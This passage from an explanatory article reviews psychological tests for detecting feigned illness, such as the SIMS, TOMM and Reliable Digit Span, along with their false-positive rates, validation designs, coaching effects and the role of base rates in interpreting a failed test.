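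The SIMS misses about half as many feigners, which matters in a screen because people who pass may get no further test. However, a third of honest people fail it. That is acceptable if failing leads only to a longer interview, but treating a failed SIMS as proof of feigning would be a serious error. Detullio and colleagues likewise warn against classifying anyone as malingering from the M-FAST score alone.

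People who fail the screen often do not meet the criteria for feigning on the longer interview. Tylicki cites a study in which 66% of the people who exceeded the M-FAST cut score met the criteria on the original SIRS, but only 42% did on the SIRS-2. Failing both the SIMS and the SIRS is also weaker evidence than failing two independent tests, because their scores correlated at 0.81 in the prison study.

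Critics of the SIMS object that many of its items describe real illness. For example, van Impelen and colleagues quote "I have difficulty recognising written and spoken words", which could be true of someone who has had a stroke, and "When I can't remember something, hints do not help", which could be true of someone with dementia. On this view, the SIMS is partly a list of amplified symptoms that psychologists read as unlikely ones, which would explain its low specificity.

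The best defence is that the cut score applies to the total across all five areas, so a stroke patient who truthfully endorses several neurological items would still need 17 points to fail. This defence is weaker for people with several problems at once, or with low intelligence, which affects memory and reading as well as answers to the items about intelligence.

Van Impelen and colleagues tested 57 men in a Dutch forensic hospital. Only five scored above 16. Three of the five had an IQ below 75, as the critics would expect, but IQ was not significantly related to SIMS scores across the whole sample. Staff excluded men with severe psychosis or severe intellectual disability, so the sample leaves out many of the patients who matter most to the dispute. The remaining men had a reason to appear well, since progress in treatment earned them privileges.

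The dispute over the items is easier to handle in an individual case than in a group average. If a man with an IQ of 70 scores 20 on the SIMS, the psychologist can go through the items he endorsed, ask him for examples and check those examples against his medical and school records. If most of his points come from problems that the records confirm, the score is weak evidence of feigning.

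## Forced-choice memory tests and scores below chance

People who say they cannot concentrate or remember things often take tests of memory and attention as well as questionnaires. The MMPI and the SIRS are little help in judging whether those people did their best on the ability tests, so psychologists use performance validity tests (PVTs). Many common PVTs are *forced-choice* tests, in which the examinee sees some words or pictures, then picks out each one from a pair that also contains a new one. Someone who remembers nothing will still get about half right by guessing, so a psychologist can calculate how unlikely a very low score would be from guessing alone, without needing a reference group.

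### The Test of Memory Malingering

The psychologist Tom Tombaugh's Test of Memory Malingering (TOMM) came out in 1996 and is among the most studied of these tests.

1. The examinee looks at 50 line drawings, one at a time, for a few seconds each.
2. The psychologist shows 50 pairs of drawings, and the examinee picks the one they saw before.
3. The psychologist repeats both steps with the same drawings. This is Trial 2, which usually decides the result.
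4. After a delay, the psychologist can add a retention trial.

Recognising a picture takes little memory, and most people with brain injuries do well even with 50 pictures to learn. The task sounds hard, though, so someone faking a poor memory is likely to assume that a patient would miss many of the pictures. McWhirter, Ritchie and colleagues (2020), in *Performance validity test failure in clinical populations*, describe a study in which only 2 of 20 people with Korsakoff's syndrome, which causes severe amnesia, failed Trial 2. They also describe three people who had lost tissue on both sides of the brain in the hippocampus, which forms new memories. All three passed the Word Memory Test, a forced-choice test that uses words.

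According to the distributor's description, Pearson's *Test of Memory Malingering* (1996), the TOMM has two cut scores, one based on chance and the other on the scores of impaired patients.

### Scores below chance

Suppose the man from the truck case takes the TOMM and gets 14 of the 50 pairs right. If he guessed every time, the probability of getting k or fewer right would be

P(k or fewer) = [C(50,0) + C(50,1) + … + C(50,k)] / 2⁵⁰

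where C(50,i) is the number of ways to get exactly i pairs right. The expected score is 25, with a standard deviation of about 3.5.

| Pairs right | Probability of this score or lower by guessing |
|---|---|
| 20 | 10% |
| 18 | 3.2% |
| 16 | 0.8% |
| 14 | 0.13% |
| 10 | 0.001% |

A guesser has less than a 5% chance of scoring 18 or lower, and any higher cutoff would raise that chance above 5%. McWhirter and colleagues set a slightly lower limit of fewer than 18, which a guesser has a 1.6% chance of scoring.

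An honest person should do no worse than someone guessing on every pair, because any real memory raises the score. Someone who remembers only ten of the drawings and guesses on the other 40 pairs has about a 1 in 11,000 chance of scoring 18 or less. The man scored 14, so he almost certainly recognised many of the drawings and chose the other one in those pairs.

A below-chance score on a forced-choice test is the strongest evidence of deliberate distortion in this field. A high score on an infrequency scale is suspicious only if the examinee resembles the people in the reference group, whereas the probability of getting a given TOMM score by guessing is the same for a professor and for someone with severe amnesia. A below-chance score is also evidence of what the person knew, while a high infrequency score could come from illness.

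Someone who misunderstood the instructions and picked the new drawing each time could also score close to zero, so the psychologist should check what the examinee thought the task was. Someone who guesses throughout both trials and the retention trial has about a 9% chance of scoring 18 or lower at least once, if the trials are independent. A single score of 18 is therefore much weaker evidence than a score of 10.

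A score below chance does not show why the person avoided the right answers. They may want money, or they may have a real injury and fear that their doctor will not believe it unless they do very badly. Diagnostic criteria for malingering therefore also require evidence of an incentive.

Scores below chance are rare, which is the main practical limitation. Langeluddecke and Lucas (2003), in *Quantitative measures of memory malingering on the Wechsler Memory Scale*, cite research in which fewer than 30% of malingerers scored below chance. A feigner doesn't need to do that badly to look forgetful. In *Using the yes/no recognition response pattern to detect memory malingering*, 20 people told to feign averaged 33 out of 50 on Trial 2. One of them scored 6, and a guesser would score that low about once in 60 million attempts. At least one scored 50. Eleven real claimants whom the researchers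 considered probable malingerers averaged 35, with scores from 16 to 43.

### Scores below 45

To catch the feigners who score above chance, psychologists use a second cut score and treat anything below 45 on Trial 2 as a failure. Chance cannot justify this cut. Someone who remembers r pictures and guesses on the rest will score about

25 + r/2

An honest person who remembers 20 of the 50 pictures and guesses on the other 30 should score about 35. A feigner who recognises all 50 and deliberately misses 15 would get the same score. To tell which explanation is more likely, the psychologist has to know how often real patients score as low as 35.

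According to MHS, the test's publisher, the TOMM's developers first gave a preliminary version to 405 healthy people aged 16 to 84 and then revised it. They based the second cut score on people with head injuries and other cognitive impairments, most of whom scored at least 45. A score of 40, like a high Fp score, is therefore evidence because it is unusual among patients, and its meaning depends on whether the examinee resembles the patients the developers tested.

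Developers of PVTs usually fix specificity at 90% or more, and Sollman and Berry measured how much sensitivity that leaves. Their 2011 meta-analysis, *Detection of Inadequate Effort on Neuropsychological Testing*, covered studies up to October 2010 and included only tests with at least three comparisons of feigners with honest patients. Five tests met the criteria, including the TOMM and the Word Memory Test. Roor, Peters and colleagues (2023) report in *Performance Validity Test Failure in the Clinical Population* that average specificity was 90% and average sensitivity was 69%. The tests therefore miss about three feigners in ten, far fewer than a rule that counts only scores below chance would miss.

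The American Academy of Clinical Neuropsychology's 2021 consensus statement sets the same 90% target for honest patients with real impairment, since a cut score that passes 90% of healthy volunteers might fail many of these patients. In the workshop by Whiteside and colleagues, Michael Basso says that the 2021 statement and its 2009 predecessor have made performance validity testing the norm in neuropsychology. Psychologists rarely tested performance validity before the 1990s.

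### Measures embedded in ability tests

A psychologist can also look for poor performance in ability tests that the examinee is taking anyway. Reliable Digit Span, the best-known of these embedded measures, uses the part of the Wechsler intelligence test in which people repeat strings of digits. The psychologist adds the length of the longest string the examinee can reliably repeat forwards to the length of the longest they can reliably repeat backwards. Someone who manages five digits forwards and four backwards scores 9. Under a common cut score, 7 or less is a failure.

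This takes no extra time, and an examinee is less likely to recognise it as a validity test. But digit span is also a real ability that illness can reduce. The table shows how many patients scored at or below each of three possible cut scores in studies that McWhirter and colleagues reviewed.

| Patients | 5 or less | 6 or less | 7 or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild cognitive impairment (168) | 1% | 5% | 19% |
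| Epilepsy or suspected seizures (63) | 10% | 15% | 23% |
| Alzheimer's disease (133) | 8% | 20% | 39% |

If these patients were all doing their best, a cut score of 6 would be enough for 90% specificity in people with mild cognitive impairment, but the other two groups would need a cut score of 5. Lowering the cut score also lets more feigners pass. Roor and colleagues conclude that separate tests are generally more accurate than embedded ones.

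In a study of 15 people with aphasia (a loss of language) after a stroke, failure rates depended heavily on the task. Seventy-three percent failed Reliable Digit Span, which requires speech, but only one failed Trial 2 of the TOMM, which uses pictures.

Basso describes a comparison of 473 White and 58 African-American veterans. False positives were more common among the African-American veterans, even after the researchers adjusted for age, education and sex, and the difference was largest on timed embedded tasks.

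A long battery can contain many embedded measures, so an honest person has many chances to fail one. *Cognitive Underperformance in a Mixed Neuropsychiatric Sample at Diagnostic Evaluation* found that 10% to 30% of adults being assessed for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) performed implausibly badly. The researchers did not settle how many failures a psychologist should require.

### Failure among patients with no known incentive

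McWhirter and colleagues reviewed 69 studies of adults with a specific diagnosis to find out how often patients fail PVTs when they have no obvious reason to. They excluded forensic groups, military groups and samples in which at least half the people were suing or seeking benefits.

| Patients | Test | Number tested | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild Alzheimer's disease | Word Memory Test | 20 | 90% |
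| Advanced dementia | Medical Symptom Validity Test | 18 | 83% |
| Dementia | TOMM | 21 | 76% |
| Schizophrenia | Word Memory Test | 64 | 72% |
| IQ of 40 to 69 | Rey 15-Item Test | 16 | 38% |
| Moderate or severe brain injury | Word Memory Test | 228 | 28% |
| Chronic fatigue syndrome | Amsterdam Short-Term Memory Test | 1,526 | 25% |
| Epilepsy | TOMM | 246 | 13% |
| Depression (inpatients) | TOMM | 26 | 0% |

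The 76% comes from Teichner and Wagner (2004), in *The Test of Memory Malingering (TOMM)*, who tested 78 people referred for memory complaints. None of the 21 who were cognitively intact failed, and only 3 of the 36 with impairment short of dementia did. Failure rose with the severity of the illness, which is hard to explain by feigning. Results after brain injury are similar. On the delayed part of the Medical Symptom Validity Test, another forced-choice memory test, five of nine patients failed while still confused and forming few new memories. About 10% of those who had come out of that state failed, and none of the 17 who were fully oriented did.

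McWhirter and colleagues argue that cut scores between 80% and 90% correct make the forced-choice format redundant. The test then works like any other very easy task, and a person can fail it because pain, fatigue or worry takes up their attention. They add that a failure above chance does not show that the person intended to fail. An honest person who remembers 20 of 50 pictures and guesses the rest will also score about 35.

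Their explanation in terms of attention is less certain. One study tested parents with intellectual deficits who were trying to regain custody of their children and so had good reason to do well. Only 5% of the 223 parents with an IQ above 70 failed the Word Memory Test. Among those with an IQ of 70 or below, 2 of 14 failed it, and none of 17 failed the Medical Symptom Validity Test. These parents were presumably anxious too, so distraction alone did not make many of them fail. The groups with IQs of 70 or below were too small to show that the tests are safe to use with people in that range.

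McWhirter and colleagues also suggest that some people with functional disorders, whose symptoms are real but do not come from structural damage, fail because they try too hard. *Differentiating Functional Cognitive Disorder from Early Neurodegeneration* (Ball, Swirski and colleagues, 2021), which may be relevant here, compared 21 people with functional memory problems and 17 with early degenerative disease. Both groups did equally badly at recognising words from a list, but the functional group was better at recalling them after a delay (an average T score of 40 against 32), even though recall is usually harder. A psychologist who expects feigners to fail easy tasks might read this pattern as feigning, but Ball and colleagues see it as a feature of the disorder. The study can't settle which reading is correct, because its diagnoses already relied on inconsistencies between complaints and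 everyday functioning.

### The replies

Larrabee, Boone and colleagues (2020) objected in a letter to the journal that PVTs require little effort even from people with significant cognitive impairment, and that McWhirter and colleagues had mischaracterised them as sensitive tests of attention. In a second letter, Kemp and Kapur (2020) complained that one person had done the whole search and that the review did not rate the quality of the studies. McWhirter and colleagues replied that Kemp and Kapur had identified only one eligible study that the search had missed, and that 11% of the 45 dementia patients in that study had failed, in line with the review. Both sides have a professional interest in the dispute, since everyone who signed Larrabee's letter consults in legal cases and three of the four people on McWhirter's team give evidence in court.

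Roor and colleagues replied more substantially with a new meta-analysis. They used only the five tests from Sollman and Berry's work and excluded people with dementia or intellectual disability, because experts already advise against using the standard cut scores for them. Across 47 studies and 6,484 patients, 16% failed, with rates of 25% on the Word Memory Test and 9% on the TOMM.

In the four studies that excluded people with possible external incentives, 10% of patients failed. Roor and colleagues take the lower rate as evidence that incentives matter. But a 10% failure rate would also be expected if every patient in those studies was honest and the tests had 90% specificity, so it does not show that any of them were underperforming.

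The new analysis also contradicts McWhirter and colleagues on functional disorders. Among people with functional seizures, which look like epileptic seizures but have a different cause, 33% failed, compared with 11% of people with epilepsy. *Cognition and metacognition in functional motor symptoms and functional seizures* (2026) found failure rates of only 2% to 8%, with no significant difference between patients and controls. Its participants were research volunteers, whereas many of the patients in the earlier studies were having clinical assessments, and some were receiving or seeking disability benefits. This difference may explain much of the gap in failure rates.

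Excluding people with dementia makes the tests look more accurate, but psychologists often give the tests to find out whether someone has dementia. A psychologist who doesn't yet know that a patient has dementia can't follow the advice to avoid the standard cut score for such patients. This could affect people like the patients with early-onset Alzheimer's disease whom clinicians had diagnosed as malingering.

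One remedy is to look at the pattern of scores as well as the total. The Word Memory Test has easy and hard parts, and someone with real memory loss should do much worse on the hard ones. In one study, 71% of 42 people with dementia failed the easy parts, but all of those who failed showed this pattern. However, the test's own author defined the pattern, and a feigner who realises they should do worse on the hard parts could produce it too.

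Cut scores for particular illnesses would also help, but researchers have to collect the data one illness at a time. Loring objects that most PVTs lack systematic data for specific clinical groups, such as the Word Memory Test in multiple sclerosis. *Performance validity in outpatients with multiple sclerosis and cognitive complaints* shows why such data are hard to interpret. Eighteen of 62 patients with cognitive impairment (29%) performed invalidly, compared with 2 of 37 without it. Impairment may have caused the failures, but people who underperform will also look impaired. Those who failed had more brain lesions than the unimpaired patients, so they were ill even if they underperformed.

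McWhirter and colleagues compare a failed PVT to a brain scan that is blurred because the patient moved. The doctor can't read the scan, whether the patient moved because of restlessness, pain or unwillingness to cooperate. Similarly, a psychologist who sees a TOMM score of 38 has good reason to distrust low scores on the other memory tests, but would need further evidence to conclude that the examinee was feigning.

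### When symptom and performance results disagree

People often fail a symptom validity test (SVT) and pass a performance validity test (PVT), or the reverse. Some of this disagreement is test error. Suppose each test flags 69% of people who distort both their symptoms and their performance, and passes 90% of honest people. If the errors are independent, 43% of those who distort will fail exactly one test, as will 18% of honest people.

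People also distort selectively. If the woman from the shop is feigning PTSD, her claim depends on nightmares and fear, so she has little reason to pretend that she can't recognise drawings. She could score very high on Fp and still get 50 on the TOMM. Someone who claims brain damage after a fall may score low on the TOMM but insist that he was perfectly happy before the fall and has been since.

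Illness can also make the results of symptom scales and forced-choice memory tests differ. Severe depression raises scores on scales such as F, but none of the 26 depressed inpatients in McWhirter and colleagues' review failed the TOMM. People with dementia may fail the TOMM while reporting very few symptoms, partly because some do not notice how much they forget.

For this reason, Whiteside recommends using both kinds of test in any legal case, and a psychologist should apply each result only to the evidence it concerns. If the woman passes the TOMM but has a high Fp score, her memory scores are probably usable, but the psychologist should look for other evidence of the symptoms she describes.

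## Validating a detector when nobody knows who is feigning

To measure a test's sensitivity, researchers need a group of feigners. Successful feigners never end up in such a group, because they get the diagnosis they wanted and count as genuine patients.

This can make a test look much better than it is. Suppose 100 claimants are feigning, 40 of them clumsily and 60 skilfully, and a test flags 36 of the clumsy ones and 12 of the skilled ones. Its real sensitivity is 48%. If researchers can identify only the clumsy feigners, they will report a sensitivity of 90% and count the 12 skilled feigners it flagged as false alarms.

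### Four ways to form the groups

In a simulation design, researchers instruct some participants to feign and others to answer honestly, so they know who is feigning. If they assign the instructions at random, the two groups otherwise differ only by chance. But they have to assume that a student who pretends to be ill for course credit behaves like a claimant with money or freedom at stake. Pouso, Miranda and colleagues, in *Estimating the Efficacy of the Gough’s F–K Index to Detect Simulation* (2025), point out that simulators try to look as ill as possible without worrying about getting caught, while real feigners have to avoid detection. Random assignment also doesn't make simulators comparable with genuine patients, who may differ from them in age and schooling as well as health.

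In a known-groups design, researchers sort real examinees into feigning and honest groups using other evidence, such as an interview, the judgment of hospital staff or formal diagnostic criteria. The examinees all come from the same kind of setting and may have a real incentive to feign. But the researchers have to assume that they sorted people correctly and that the feigners they found resemble the ones they missed.

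A differential prevalence design avoids sorting individuals. Researchers compare a group that has an incentive to feign, such as people who are suing, with a group that does not, and expect more failures in the first. If the honest people in both groups fail equally often, then

difference in failure rates = (b₁ − b₂) × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

where b₁ and b₂ are the shares of people feigning in the two groups. Suppose 18 percentage points more litigants than other patients fail a test. That could happen if feigning is 30 points more common among litigants and the test has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 90%. It could also happen if feigning is only 20 points more common and both figures are 95%. The design can show that incentives go with failure, but it can't show how accurate the test is. Even the link with incentives is uncertain if the litigants are more seriously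 ill.

The remaining option is to sort real examinees by their results on other validity tests, which Pouso and colleagues call a bootstrapping comparison. It often takes little extra work because the scores are already in the files. Researchers have to assume that the older tests are right, or at least that their mistakes differ from those of the new test. Many known-groups studies also use this method, since their "other evidence" is often a test such as the SIRS.

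Pouso and colleagues consider simulation the best design for showing what caused a difference in scores, and known groups the best for predicting what will happen in real cases. The two designs can produce very different results, as they did for the SIRS.

### The same tests in both main designs

De Marchi and Balboni (2018), in *Detecting malingering mental illness in forensics*, used both designs in Italian prisons. They gave the SIMS and three over-reporting scales to 128 male inmates, most of them awaiting trial. Two of the scales, Fp and Fc, came from the MMPI-2. Fc counts answers that are rare among criminal offenders. The third was the PAI's nine-item Negative Impression Management scale (NIM).

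For the simulation half, they took 71 men with no psychiatric history and randomly told them to feign a mental illness or to answer honestly. The known-groups half compared two groups of men with a psychiatric diagnosis:

- The 35 "genuine patients" already had a diagnosis before prison and reported many symptoms on a 90-item checklist.
- The 22 "suspected malingerers" got their first diagnosis in prison and reported few symptoms on the checklist.

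| Scale | d, simulation design | d, known-groups design |
|---|---|---|
| SIMS | 3.80 | 0.43 |
| NIM | 2.83 | 0.04 |
| Fc | 1.74 | −0.06 |
| Fp | 1.24 | 0.02 |

At a cut score of 14, lower than usual, the SIMS flagged every simulator and 17% of the honest men in the simulation half. It also flagged 77% of the suspected malingerers and 51% of the genuine patients. Its specificity was therefore 83% among men without a psychiatric history but 49% among men with one.

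De Marchi and Balboni's conclusion that only the SIMS distinguished suspected malingerers from patients is doubtful. In their own analysis, a randomly chosen suspect had about a 55% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen patient, which is within one standard error of the 50% expected by chance. They also conclude that psychologists should not rely on the SIMS alone because of its poor specificity.

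The larger problem is how the researchers sorted the men. People who feign mental illness should report many symptoms on a checklist, but the suspected malingerers had reported few only days earlier. The researchers asked the men to answer honestly and kept the results anonymous, so the men had nothing to gain by exaggerating. De Marchi and Balboni argue that malingering becomes a habit once it starts, but a habitual malingerer would presumably have exaggerated on the checklist too. They also note that inmates can easily get a diagnosis of anxiety or depression. Many of the 22 may simply have had mild problems and a prescription.

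The effects in the known-groups half may therefore be tiny because the scales fail with real malingerers or because the group contained hardly any. The result for the genuine patients is more informative, because they were diagnosed before they had a criminal case to escape. Either the SIMS wrongly flags many ill prisoners, or about half of these men were exaggerating, which De Marchi and Balboni think possible but unlikely.

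### How the comparison group changes the result

Pouso and colleagues examined the choice of honest group in a meta-analysis of the F-K index, the MMPI-2 measure that subtracts defensiveness from rare answers. They collected 77 effect sizes from 54 studies. In 24 of them, the comparison was between simulators and the honest group from the same study, and the average d was 3.46. In the other 53, Pouso and colleagues compared simulators with 3,158 honest respondents pooled from all the studies, and the average was 2.29. (After a correction for the unreliability of the index, the figures are 3.67 and 2.43.)

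The table also includes the d of 1.98 that Rogers and colleagues found in comparison with genuine patients. The last column assumes normally distributed scores with equal spread in both groups.

| Honest comparison group | d | Feigners flagged if 90% of honest people pass |
|---|---|---|
| Honest group from the same study | 3.46 | 99% |
| Honest respondents from all studies | 2.29 | 84% |
| Genuine patients | 1.98 | 76% |

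Researchers often match the honest group to the simulators, so both might be university students. Such a group varies less than the public, and d gets larger as the standard deviation gets smaller. If simulators average 21 points more than honest people, d is 3.5 when the standard deviation is 6 and 2.3 when it is 9.

The original effect shrinks by about a third when the honest group changes. Some of that drop may have other causes, because the two averages come from different sets of comparisons. Pouso and colleagues think even the smaller figure is too high, and suspect that simulation designs inflate it. They do not report separate results for each design, so their analysis can't test this.

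They prefer the general population as a comparison group because, in their view, a forensic psychologist has to distinguish people with psychological harm from everyone else. That is a reasonable aim when the question is whether someone is ill. But detecting feigning means distinguishing feigners from people who really are ill, so the comparison with patients is the most useful of the three.

### Coaching

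Real claimants may also know more than most simulators, because a lawyer or a website has told them about symptoms or validity checks. Rüsseler, Brett and colleagues cite a survey in which 48% of American lawyers thought they should tell clients about psychological tests (*The effect of coaching on the simulated malingering of memory impairment*, 2008).

Rüsseler and colleagues randomly assigned 123 healthy people, nearly all of them students, to four groups. One group did its best. The others imagined that they were suing a driver after a car accident and tried to fake brain damage convincingly. Of these, one group got no help and one got a description of typical symptoms. The last group got the description and three pieces of advice:

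- Tests that look easy probably are easy, even for people with brain injuries.
- People with brain injuries perform consistently, so do about equally well or badly on every test.
- Do not do too badly, because most people with brain injuries can answer some of the questions.

A week later, everyone took a forced-choice test with 100 trials. On each trial they saw a simple drawing, then picked which of two complicated drawings contained it. The researchers also tested 33 hospital patients with head injuries, most of them severe, who were not suing anyone.

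Reading a description of the symptoms did not help simulators score more like patients. Those who had read it averaged 85 correct answers and those without help averaged 88, so the researchers combined the two groups. Simulators who received advice about the tests averaged 94, much closer to the patients' 98.

| Score that counts as a failure | Patients who passed | Simulators flagged, no advice about tests | Simulators flagged, with advice |
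|---|---|---|---|
| Below 98 | 73% | 88% | 68% |
| Below 95 | 90% | 63% | 42% |
| Below 84 | 100% | 29% | 10% |

The top row is the least useful because 46% of the healthy people who did their best also failed at that cut score. At the conventional specificity of 90%, advice reduced sensitivity from 63% to 42%. With only 31 people in the advised group, that difference falls just short of statistical significance, but advised simulators escaped detection more often at every cut score.

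A determined claimant could find out more than three sentences of advice, and has more reason than a student to use it, but students may be better than most people at applying such advice. Researchers can hardly study coached feigners among real examinees, because those who use the advice well pass the tests and look honest.

### Leaving out the doubtful cases

In a known-groups study, some examinees fit neither group clearly, and researchers often leave them out. De Marchi and Balboni dropped 19 of the 76 men with a psychiatric diagnosis because their histories did not match their checklist scores. Faust (2023), in *Advancing but not yet Advanced*, reports that such exclusions can approach or exceed half of all cases.

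Suppose 100 honest patients take a new test and 20 fail. Its specificity is 80/100, or 0.80. The researchers don't know who is honest, so they also give two older tests and drop anyone who fails either. Patients who failed the new test because they were confused, exhausted or in pain are likely to have trouble with the older tests too. If this removes 15 of the 20 and nobody else, the measured specificity rises to 80/85, or 0.94, which meets the 90% standard even though the test is no better than before.

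Leaving people out has a legitimate purpose, because if some of the 15 were feigning, counting them as honest would make the test look worse than it is. But the researchers don't know how many were feigning, so the specificity could be anywhere from 0.80, if all 15 were honest, to 0.94, if none were. They should report both figures. Rubenzer's criticism of the SIRS-2 manual for leaving out indeterminate results relies on similar arithmetic.

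Faust adds that exclusions can change which test looks best, because a test's measured accuracy rises more when its studies drop more of the hard cases. A psychologist who picks the test with the highest published accuracy may therefore be picking the one with the weakest studies and, unlike the researchers, can't exclude examinees who are hard to classify.

### The charge of circularity

The psychologist Christoph Leonhard makes the most sustained critique of these studies in *Review of Statistical and Methodological Issues in the Forensic Prediction of Malingering* (2023), a two-part article in *Neuropsychology Review* that concentrates on performance validity tests (PVTs) in legal cases. Psychologists have more than 50 validity tests but no independent way to establish who is malingering. Researchers therefore use older validity tests to define the feigning group and then check whether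 a new test agrees. Leonhard also finds that the tests are collinear, meaning they correlate with one another and supply overlapping information.

Suppose, as an extreme example, that 100 patients are all honest, but ten have such severe memory loss that they fail any forced-choice memory test. Researchers define feigning as failing two older tests of this kind, so they put these ten in the feigning group and the other 90 in the honest group. If a new forced-choice test then flags all ten and passes all 90, the researchers will calculate a sensitivity and a specificity of 100%, even though nobody in the study was feigning.

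Faust points out that this method can also penalise a better test. A new test that the ten patients could pass would have a sensitivity of zero in the same study, because the researchers would count each correct result as a miss.

Overlap between tests matters in individual cases too. Faust has encountered experts who claimed 95% or even 99% certainty of malingering because someone failed two or three of the five to ten tests they gave. They took these figures from research on tests that overlapped less than their own.

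Leonhard also used a standard checklist from medical research to assess 60 validation studies of the TOMM, the most widely used PVT, and rated every one at high risk of bias.

### The replies

In an invited commentary on Leonhard's review, Faust accepts most of the main criticisms but thinks the conclusions may be too negative. He questions how Leonhard calculated the effect of exclusions, and notes that many sciences began with imperfect criteria and improved on them.

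He remarks that two perfectly valid tests would agree perfectly, so correlation, or collinearity, between tests may reflect shared accuracy, shared errors, or some of each. The results in the example would look the same if the ten patients with memory loss were feigners instead. Circular studies therefore leave a test's accuracy unknown, but they do not show that the test is inaccurate.

The dispute became harsher when Leonhard and Leonhard (2024), in the law review article *Neuropsychological Malingering Determination*, called the scientific detection of lies by such tests an illusion. *The (Small) World of Validity Test Research According to Leonhard and Leonhard* (2024) replies that they misdescribe the tests. It argues that a symptom validity test (SVT) detects over-reporting and a performance validity test (PVT) detects underperformance, so calling either a "malingering test" sets up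 a straw man. It also objects that they reviewed too little of the literature and relied naively on medical standards. Another response, *SVTs and PVTs are Not Junk Science*, appeared in March 2026.

The point about malingering is correct, and it matters when an expert claims to know someone's motive, but it doesn't answer the charge of circularity. To measure how well a test detects underperformance, researchers still need people they know to be underperforming, so they face the same problem. The objection to medical standards is stronger, because a doctor can often check a diagnostic test against a biopsy and psychologists have no equivalent. That explains why the studies fall short, but it doesn't make their accuracy figures more reliable. The reply's warning that the criticism could reduce research funding has no bearing on whether the tests work.

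### Which criticisms survive

The criticism of exclusions survives, because it is a matter of arithmetic. The only dispute is over how much difference they make in practice.

Studies that define feigning by similar tests are still open to the charge of circularity, but simulation experiments are not. Rüsseler and colleagues knew which participants were feigning because they had instructed them to do so. Their test flagged 63% of the simulators who were given no advice and 10% of the patients, a difference that overlap with another test cannot explain. It remains uncertain whether real feigners behave like the simulators.

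Circularity also undermines estimates of sensitivity more than estimates of specificity, because researchers can find people who are very probably honest without using a validity test. Examples include patients with a confirmed illness and nothing to gain, and the parents who were trying to regain custody. If such people fail the test, the result is most likely a false positive. These groups may not resemble people in court, but they give a fairly direct measure of specificity.

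Researchers have no group of confirmed feigners on which to validate a detector. The closest substitute is people who score far below chance on a forced-choice test, but most malingerers do not score that low, and those who do are probably the least careful. A detector that catches them may still miss a claimant who has learned to get a passing score, such as 46 out of 50.

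## Base rates and what a failed test is worth

Even exact figures for a test's sensitivity and specificity are not enough to calculate how likely it is that a person who fails the test is distorting. That probability, the test's *positive predictive value*, also depends on the *base rate*, the share of people in that setting who are distorting.

### From a failed test to a probability

Suppose 1,000 people take a test with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 90%, and 40% of them are feigning. The test flags 240 of the 400 feigners and 60 of the 600 honest people. Of the 300 who fail, 240 are feigning, so the positive predictive value is 80%.

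If 10% of 1,000 people feign, the same test flags 60 of the 100 feigners and 90 of the 900 honest people. The positive predictive value is now 60 out of 150, or 40%, so someone who fails is more likely to be honest than feigning.

Bayes' rule turns this count into a formula, where b is the base rate:

positive predictive value = b × sensitivity / [b × sensitivity + (1 − b) × (1 − specificity)]

The numerator is the share of examinees who feign and fail, and the denominator is the share who fail for any reason. The table compares this test with the SIMS, using a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 65% for the SIMS.

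| Base rate | Test with 60% and 90% | SIMS |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 11% | 5% |
| 10% | 40% | 22% |
| 15% | 51% | 31% |
| 30% | 72% | 53% |
| 40% | 80% | 63% |

Failing the SIMS is weaker evidence of feigning because so many honest people fail it too. The *likelihood ratio*, which is sensitivity divided by (1 − specificity), measures how strongly a failure points to feigning. It is 6 for the other test and 2.6 for the SIMS. A failure makes feigning more likely than not only if the base rate is above 1 / (1 + likelihood ratio), which is 14% for the other test and 28% for the SIMS. Published base rates fall on both sides of these thresholds.

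### The disputed base rates

Mittenberg, Patton and colleagues (2002), in *Base Rates of Malingering and Symptom Exaggeration*, surveyed members of the American Board of Clinical Neuropsychology about a year's work, 33,531 cases in all. The members reported probable malingering or symptom exaggeration in 29% of personal injury cases, 30% of disability cases, 19% of criminal cases and 8% of medical cases. The figure for mild head injury claims was 39%.

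These are practitioners' opinions, which nobody checked against an independent standard. Forced-choice scores below the cut supported the diagnosis in only 57% of suspected cases, and validity scales on personality tests did in 38%. More often, practitioners relied on impairment that seemed too severe for the condition or had the wrong pattern for it.

In 2009 Glenn Larrabee and two colleagues proposed the base rate that experts now quote most for forensic neuropsychology, 40% plus or minus 10. They based it on the survey's adjusted figure of 41% for mild head injury, an average of 40% from eleven earlier studies, and some newer results.

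Young (2015), in *Malingering in Forensic Disability-Related Assessments*, reviewed these sources and found that they counted different things. The survey had not defined malingering or exaggeration for its respondents. Rates in the eleven studies ranged from 15% to 64%. In one newer study, 57% of people who might have been exposed to nerve poisons had failed at least one of three validity tests. In another, 6.7% met the criteria for definite malingering, and the total reached 40% only when the 33.3% classed as "probable" were included.

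Young proposes 15% plus or minus 15 instead. He combined about 10% from a 2015 Institute of Medicine book on disability benefits, 15% from his own earlier book, and a little over 20% from 13 recent studies. These figures have problems too. The Institute's 10% is the share of applicants whom stricter screening would exclude from benefits, not the share who malinger.

The 13 studies average 23%, but two hardly measure a base rate. The highest figure, 59%, is the share of definite cases among 41 people already classed as malingering. The next highest, 50%, comes from a study with 50 people who failed and 50 who passed, and Young suspects that the researchers capped each group at 50. Without these two studies, the average is 17%.

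Most of the disagreement about the base rate is over whether to count probable cases. Among 305 pain patients with an incentive, 15 were classified as definite malingerers and 90 as probable, so the rate is 5% if only definite cases count and 34% if both do. Researchers usually reserve "definite" for strong evidence such as a score below chance, which fewer than 30% of malingerers produce. Counting only definite cases therefore almost certainly underestimates the rate, but the probable group may include honest people who failed a test or two.

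The two camps are also estimating different things. Young is estimating the rate of outright malingering, and he accepts that the share of people with some problem in their results could be higher than Larrabee's 40%. To calculate a positive predictive value, a psychologist needs the base rate of whatever the test detects, which is distortion for any reason. A broad estimate like Larrabee's suits that purpose better, but the result is the probability of distortion. An expert who starts from 40% and concludes that a claimant is 80% likely to be malingering has mistaken the probability of distortion for the probability of malingering.

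The choice of base rate matters for the woman who says she has PTSD after the robbery at her shop. An Fp score near 110 is about 3.5 times as common among feigners as among PTSD patients. That score raises the probability that she is feigning to 38% if the base rate is 15%, and to 70% if the base rate is 40%.

### Estimating the base rate from failed tests

Many newer estimates come from counting failed validity tests, and some of the people who fail are honest. If F is the share of examinees who fail, then

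F = b × sensitivity + (1 − b) × (1 − specificity)

and solving for the base rate gives

b = (F − 1 + specificity) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

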